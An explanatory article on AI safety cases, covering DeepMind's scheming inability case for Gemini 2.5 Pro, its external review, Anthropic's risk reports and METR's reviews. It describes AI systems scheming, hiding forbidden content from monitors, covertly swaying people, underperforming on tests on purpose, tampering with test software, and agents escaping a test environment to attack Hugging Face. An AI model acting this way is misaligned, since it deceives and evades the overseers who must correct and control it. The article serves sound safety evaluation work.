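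| Subclaims | The assistant can open only the signed-in customer's records, the login service admits only the right person, and other customers' details can't reach the assistant by another route |
| Argument | The assistant can't reveal details that never reach it |
| Evidence | Checks of the permission rule, an audit of the login service and 300,000 clean test conversations |
| Defeater | A former tenant's login still opens the records for an address after someone else has moved in |

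A safety case has to give reasons for thinking that the test conversations resemble the ones customers will have, because 300,000 clean conversations support the top claim only if they do. This argument is the part authors most easily leave out, since a good test result can seem to need no explanation.

The company can deal with the defeater by changing the system so that old logins stop working when a tenant leaves, or by narrowing the top claim to exclude homes that have changed hands. If it can show that the problem is rare enough, it can also accept the remaining risk and explain why. Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for building and judging safety cases, requires the people making the case to keep looking for defeaters until no credible doubt remains that could change the conclusion.

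### Inability, control and trustworthiness

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) describes three main forms of argument that an AI system is safe. In an inability argument, the developer tries to show that the model can't do the harm. In a control argument, the model could do it, but safeguards would stop it. In a trustworthiness argument, the model could do it, but there is good reason to trust that it won't.

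Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have written a template for an inability argument about cyberattacks. Its top claim, that releasing the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk, rests on two subclaims. The first is that the system would give no real help to attackers who use conventional methods, even with its safeguards removed. The second is that the system poses no risk of new kinds of attack.

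To support the first subclaim, a developer works out which skills an attacker would need from the model, designs proxy tasks that stand in for those skills, and shows that the model fails them. The second subclaim is much harder to support, because nobody can design a proxy for an attack that nobody has thought of. Feakins and colleagues also point out that the template attaches evidence directly to this subclaim, without an argument connecting the two.

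A developer who makes an inability argument doesn't have to work out what the model is inclined to do, which is the hardest thing to establish about it. The developer must instead show that the model lacks an ability, and Barnett and Thiergart argue that evals can't do this. An inability argument also goes out of date, because companies are constantly trying to make their models more capable.

### Starting before the model exists

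Engineers in other industries start a safety case when they begin designing a system, and they keep the case up to date until they retire the system. Most published AI safety cases begin after training and rely heavily on evals of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues say that such a case presents a model as safe because its developer couldn't find anything wrong with it. Engineers test aircraft engines by throwing birds into them, but they consider an aircraft safe because of decisions they made throughout its development, not because it didn't crash in tests.

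They show what a longer case might look like for chemical and biological weapons. The developer first identifies the source of the danger, which is relevant knowledge in the training data. It removes what it can, trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, and adds further safeguards because that training is imperfect. At each stage, the developer records the remaining risk and names someone responsible for accepting it. An outsider can then see which decisions reduced the risk, as well as how the model scored at the end.

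An AI developer can't plan everything this way. Lee and colleagues point out that people discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. A supplier may also change its model without telling the companies that build on it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that developers set out the claims at design time, along with the evidence each claim will need, and add results from testing and use as they arrive. This seems workable for the electricity company. If it had begun its safety case before building the assistant, it could have found the problem with former tenants while still choosing a login system.

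### Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In May 2025, Google DeepMind published an inability case about scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. It covers the use of Gemini 2.5 Pro inside the company. Six outside reviewers examined the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

DeepMind's argument has two steps:

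1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and basic situational awareness, which means knowing what it is and where it is running, and being able to use that knowledge.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities.

If both steps are correct, the model can't cause severe harm even if it is misaligned. DeepMind supports the first step mainly by comparing AI with employees. It argues that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over their companies, so an AI under similar oversight would need to be equally skilled at avoiding notice. DeepMind also cites researchers who have described how a scheming model would use situational awareness.

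The second step depends on evals, five of which test stealth. In one, the model had to exploit an opportunity for subversion and then hide what it had done. In another, it had to phrase forbidden content so that an automatic monitor would miss it. A third tested whether the model could secretly push a person towards a bad decision. Another 11 test situational awareness. In most of these, the model worked on a Linux computer and could finish its task only by realising that it had to change a configuration file.

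Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on the first two stealth tests and generally failed the tests of situational awareness. Models did better at influencing people, swaying their decisions 35 to 56% of the time without being caught. DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro was "almost certainly incapable" of causing severe harm through scheming, and expected the same to hold for its immediate successors within four months.

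DeepMind also published a list of possible defeaters. A model might write code that no human reviewer can follow, or act too fast for anyone to intervene. Staff might supervise AI less closely than they supervise each other, especially if it produces more code than they can read. The tests might be too narrow, or the model might have held back on purpose. DeepMind had compared the model with only a few people, and their results varied a lot. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing all this, which made the case much easier to criticise.

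### Whether the argument holds together

The reviewers each worked about one day a week for three months, or roughly four person-months in total. They had little contact with DeepMind, which clarified the top claim before they started and could comment on a draft of their paper near the end. They couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on a release or had written it only as research. DeepMind's published description of the model cites the case, but its safety framework calls this area of work exploratory. The reviewers judged the case by the standard for a release decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

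The reviewers found the top claim much broader than the argument for it. The claim covers any severe harm that a misaligned model might cause, while the argument covers only harm through scheming. DeepMind also didn't define severe harm in the case, and has written elsewhere that society should decide the threshold. The reviewers therefore had to choose their own threshold, which was losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

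The case was also unclear about which system it covered. DeepMind mainly tested the model alone, but staff would use it with tools, stored memories, permissions and monitors. The reviewers' diagram had 11 components, and the evals had tested one of them. "Internal deployment" could mean use within DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Android, Chrome and Search.

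This matters because the other components can supply what the model lacks. A model that can't work out where it is running may find out from its instructions. A series of harmless-looking steps can add up to harm even if the model has no special skill at concealment. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues therefore reject the first step of the argument as it stands, and say DeepMind should try to show that the model lacks both abilities.

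They also give counterexamples to DeepMind's claim that "humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and may have cost Britain alone more than $2 billion. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders to the stock market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million.

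Knight Capital's loss was less than half the reviewers' threshold for severe harm, so only the CrowdStrike example refutes the claim directly. Both incidents were also accidents, and DeepMind was presumably thinking of deliberate sabotage. But if an honest mistake can get past a company's checks and cause this much damage, a saboteur could disguise an attack as one, which would take some deception but probably not the skill of the world's best spies.

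One of the scenarios the reviewers published in April 2026 involves no scheming. A researcher tests an agent in an isolated environment but mistakenly gives it a powerful account and open internet access, and the agent uses them to establish itself on outside computers. In July, OpenAI's agents got out of a test environment with similar weaknesses and attacked Hugging Face. The details differ, but a safety case limited to stealth and situational awareness would not have covered much of what went wrong.

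### Evidence for narrow claims and broad ones

To weigh a test result, the reviewers asked how much more likely it would be if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a model without some ability would fail a test 90% of the time, and a model with the ability would fail only 10% of the time. A failure is then strong evidence that the ability is absent, and would raise an assessor's confidence in its absence from 50% to 90%. But a narrow test, or a model that performs below its ability, might raise the 10% failure rate to 60%. The same failure would then raise the assessor's confidence only from 50% to 60%.

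The reviewers used verbal ratings for DeepMind's tests instead of publishing figures like these, because any numbers would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped.

| DeepMind's claim | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tasks reflect the skills that real scheming would need | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tasks | Moderate |
| The model lacks the stealth of the most skilled humans | Weak |
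| The model fails the situational awareness tasks | Moderate |
| A model that fails those tasks lacks basic situational awareness | Weak |
| The model lacks enough situational awareness to cause severe harm | Weak |

The evidence supports claims about the tests better than claims about the model's abilities in real use. Nine of the 11 tests of situational awareness require the same insight about a configuration file, so the reviewers count only about three distinct tests. A model could fail all nine because it gives up easily or uses its tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Each test also ran in a single session, so none could measure what a model might learn about its surroundings over weeks of work.

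Some of the stealth results were more informative. To cover its tracks, the model had to do several things well, and a model as stealthy as the best humans should have done better. The test of influencing decisions gave weak evidence for that level of stealth, because models often succeeded at it, but it may measure persuasion more than stealth.

### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also wrote three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case fails to support its conclusion. A counter-case doesn't have to show that the system is dangerous.

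The first concerns the evals. DeepMind didn't rule out that the model had underperformed on purpose, or argue that tests of behaviour are enough to support a claim this serious. The reviewers add that evals of stealth will eventually stop working, because a sufficiently stealthy model would go undetected, and that DeepMind had no plan for detecting when this had happened.

The second counter-case challenges DeepMind's assumption that human oversight would be at least as strict for AI as for employees. DeepMind didn't say who reviews the model's work, how fast they can intervene or who can switch it off. Many copies of one model can make the same mistake at once, and people tend to check less carefully as they come to trust a machine. AI may also write some of the software that monitors it, in which case the oversight is no longer independent of the model.

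The third is directed against relying on product evidence alone. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list four ways in which a case based only on evals can fail, however good the evals are:

- the company changes the model after testing it
- the testing software has faults, or the model has tampered with it
- commercial pressure leads managers to weaken the safeguards
- the people who run the tests lack the skill or the freedom to report problems

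A test of the model can't rule any of these out, because they depend on how the company works. This is the best of the three counter-cases, and the incidents of 2026 support it. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, staff had already seen warning signs that never reached the people who could have acted on them.

Bloomfield helped develop the method that the reviewers used, and had already argued that black-box tests can't support claims about catastrophic harm. It isn't surprising that the review reached the same conclusion. But readers can check most of its specific criticisms, such as the missing definition of severe harm and the nine similar tests, without accepting his general view. The reviewers say the gaps reflect the state of the field more than any particular failing of DeepMind.

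### Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes its arguments in periodic risk reports, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets rules for what the reports contain and when outsiders review them. The August 2026 report covers four kinds of risk in 186 pages. Its section on misalignment is effectively a safety case, though it isn't labeled as one. The section has eight main claims, supporting subclaims and a list of limitations, and it combines all three forms of argument.

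| Form of argument | One of Anthropic's claims | How likely Anthropic considers it |
|---|---|---|
| Inability | The models have strong covert capabilities | Unlikely |
| Trustworthiness | The models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed | Very unlikely |
| Control | Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from such misalignment | Somewhat likely |

Combining them is sensible, because a catastrophe may then require all three arguments to fail. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has strong covert capabilities, a 5% chance that it has hidden misalignment and a 40% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.4%. But a model with strong covert capabilities would be better at hiding misalignment from its testers and at getting past safeguards. If those capabilities raise the other two chances to 15% and 80%, the total becomes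 2.4%, which is six times as high. (These figures are invented, and Anthropic's claims use words.)

The subclaims have a similar weakness. Anthropic bases its judgment of "very unlikely" partly on its experience with earlier models and partly on its alignment assessment of the current ones. Both help, but the experience with earlier models is reassuring only if Anthropic would have noticed hidden misalignment in them. If its tests routinely miss such misalignment, both subclaims fail. Anthropic acknowledges in the report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities and more evaluation awareness than it believes.

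Control arguments also depend on whether the safeguards are running. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that detects dangerous requests. The company then raised its rating for the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, including for the period already past. No eval of the model could have revealed the gap, because the fault was in the safeguards around the model.

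### METR's reviews

METR has reviewed Anthropic's arguments since the first pilot report in 2025. In that report, Anthropic argued that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was "very low but not negligible". METR read an unredacted version and agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

Later reviews were more mixed. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 clearly, but should have done more analysis in some places. In May, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported a different claim, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. As with a counter-case, METR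 could reject the argument without claiming that the risk was high.

METR reviewed two parts of the August report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work "relatively lightweight" because they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither. METR says it changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's check.

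METR had much more access for the section on automated research. Anthropic watches for a threshold at which AI dramatically speeds up its progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that, for the threshold to be met, the company has to observe or expect progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, plausibly caused by AI's research work.

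The public report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in the private version. Its central estimate there was just below two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, but it thought the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

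METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but METR thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Cotra of METR, writing personally and without having seen the private evidence, argued that Anthropic had crossed it. Cotra also quoted an early-November securities filing in which the company said it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

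METR's access clearly made a difference, since nobody who read only the public report could have known how close the estimate was to two. However, outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep useful information from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing. It adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have disagreed.

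Mowshowitz was at first sceptical about Anthropic's reports. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, he says he was wrong, because the company has revealed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it didn't have to disclose. A safety case can be useful in this way even to readers who reject its conclusion.

### Putting a number on confidence

The top claim about the billing assistant includes its failure rate, but the company also needs to know how confident to be in the argument for that claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues tried to calculate this confidence for a small part of the cyberattack argument.

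That part had seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent and each deserves confidence c, the confidence in the whole is

c⁷

If a safety case has seven independent components and we are 95% confident in each, our confidence in the whole is only about 70%. To reach 95% for the whole, we need about 99.3% for each component. The researchers also added up the doubts, which gives a lower limit on confidence even when the components aren't independent. Seven doubts of 0.7% add up to 4.9%, so confidence in the whole is at least 95.1%, nearly the same result. A complete safety case has many more components. With 50, each would need about 99.9%, and few people could honestly claim that much confidence in a prediction of what attackers will do next year.

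Separate arguments for the same claim can raise confidence in it. If two independent arguments each deserve 80% confidence, there is only a 4% chance that both fail. But if both assume that the model didn't hold back in its tests, and there is a 10% chance that it did, then together they can't justify more than 90% confidence.

Doubts about the argument can matter far more than the failure rate in the claim. Suppose the electricity company is 95% confident in its argument that the assistant leaks details in at most one in 100,000 conversations. If the argument is wrong, the company thinks the rate could be as high as one in 100. The overall chance of a leak in a conversation could then be as high as

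0.95 × 1/100,000 + 0.05 × 1/100 ≈ 1 in 2,000

This is about 50 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. More test conversations won't reduce that doubt if it is about whether the tests resemble real use.

One established way to get the numbers for each component is the Delphi method, in which several experts give estimates, read each other's reasons and can then revise. Barrett, Fox and colleagues propose using language models as the experts, which would make the process easier to repeat and inspect. But repeating the process doesn't make the estimates accurate, and models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes.

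Barrett, Fox and colleagues found it hard to produce credible numbers, but they think the attempt is worthwhile because it forces people to examine each component and shows them which doubts to work on first. Similarly, the reviewers of DeepMind's case valued the discipline of weighing evidence formally but said that its outputs were "not directly useful".

### The risk of arguing for a decision already made

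A company that writes a safety case usually wants to release the system, so its staff may look harder for evidence that the system is safe than for evidence that it isn't (confirmation bias). According to Feakins and colleagues, Greenblatt, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, has criticised safety cases for their bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse. He thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead.

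Safety engineers have worried about this for decades. They use "paper safety" to mean documents that people write to satisfy a rule and that change nothing about the system. Feakins and colleagues reply that Greenblatt's criticism applies to safety cases that developers write at the end. In their view, a good case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, when the results can still change the design. This partly answers the objection, because starting earlier gives engineers more chances to act on bad news, but the company still has an interest in a favourable conclusion.

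Outside reviewers address that interest more directly. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues followed Leveson's advice to start by trying to show that the system isn't safe. Each reviewer read DeepMind's case alone before the group discussed it, so that they wouldn't just adopt each other's opinions. They also recommend naming the organisation, rather than individual employees, as the author of a safety case, because people find it easier to accept criticism that isn't aimed at them.

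Some AI researchers have proposed pairing each safety case with a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases. That history is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that an opposing argument is useless. The three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument served much the same purpose, though they aimed only to show that its conclusion lacked support, which is easier than showing that the system is dangerous.

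AI developers rarely allow enough time for a safety case to be reviewed. DeepMind expected the conclusion of its safety case to hold for new models for only four months. The review took three months and began well after DeepMind had published the case. To influence a release, reviewers would have to start while the developer was still training the model, and review the case again whenever a new version changed something the argument relied on.
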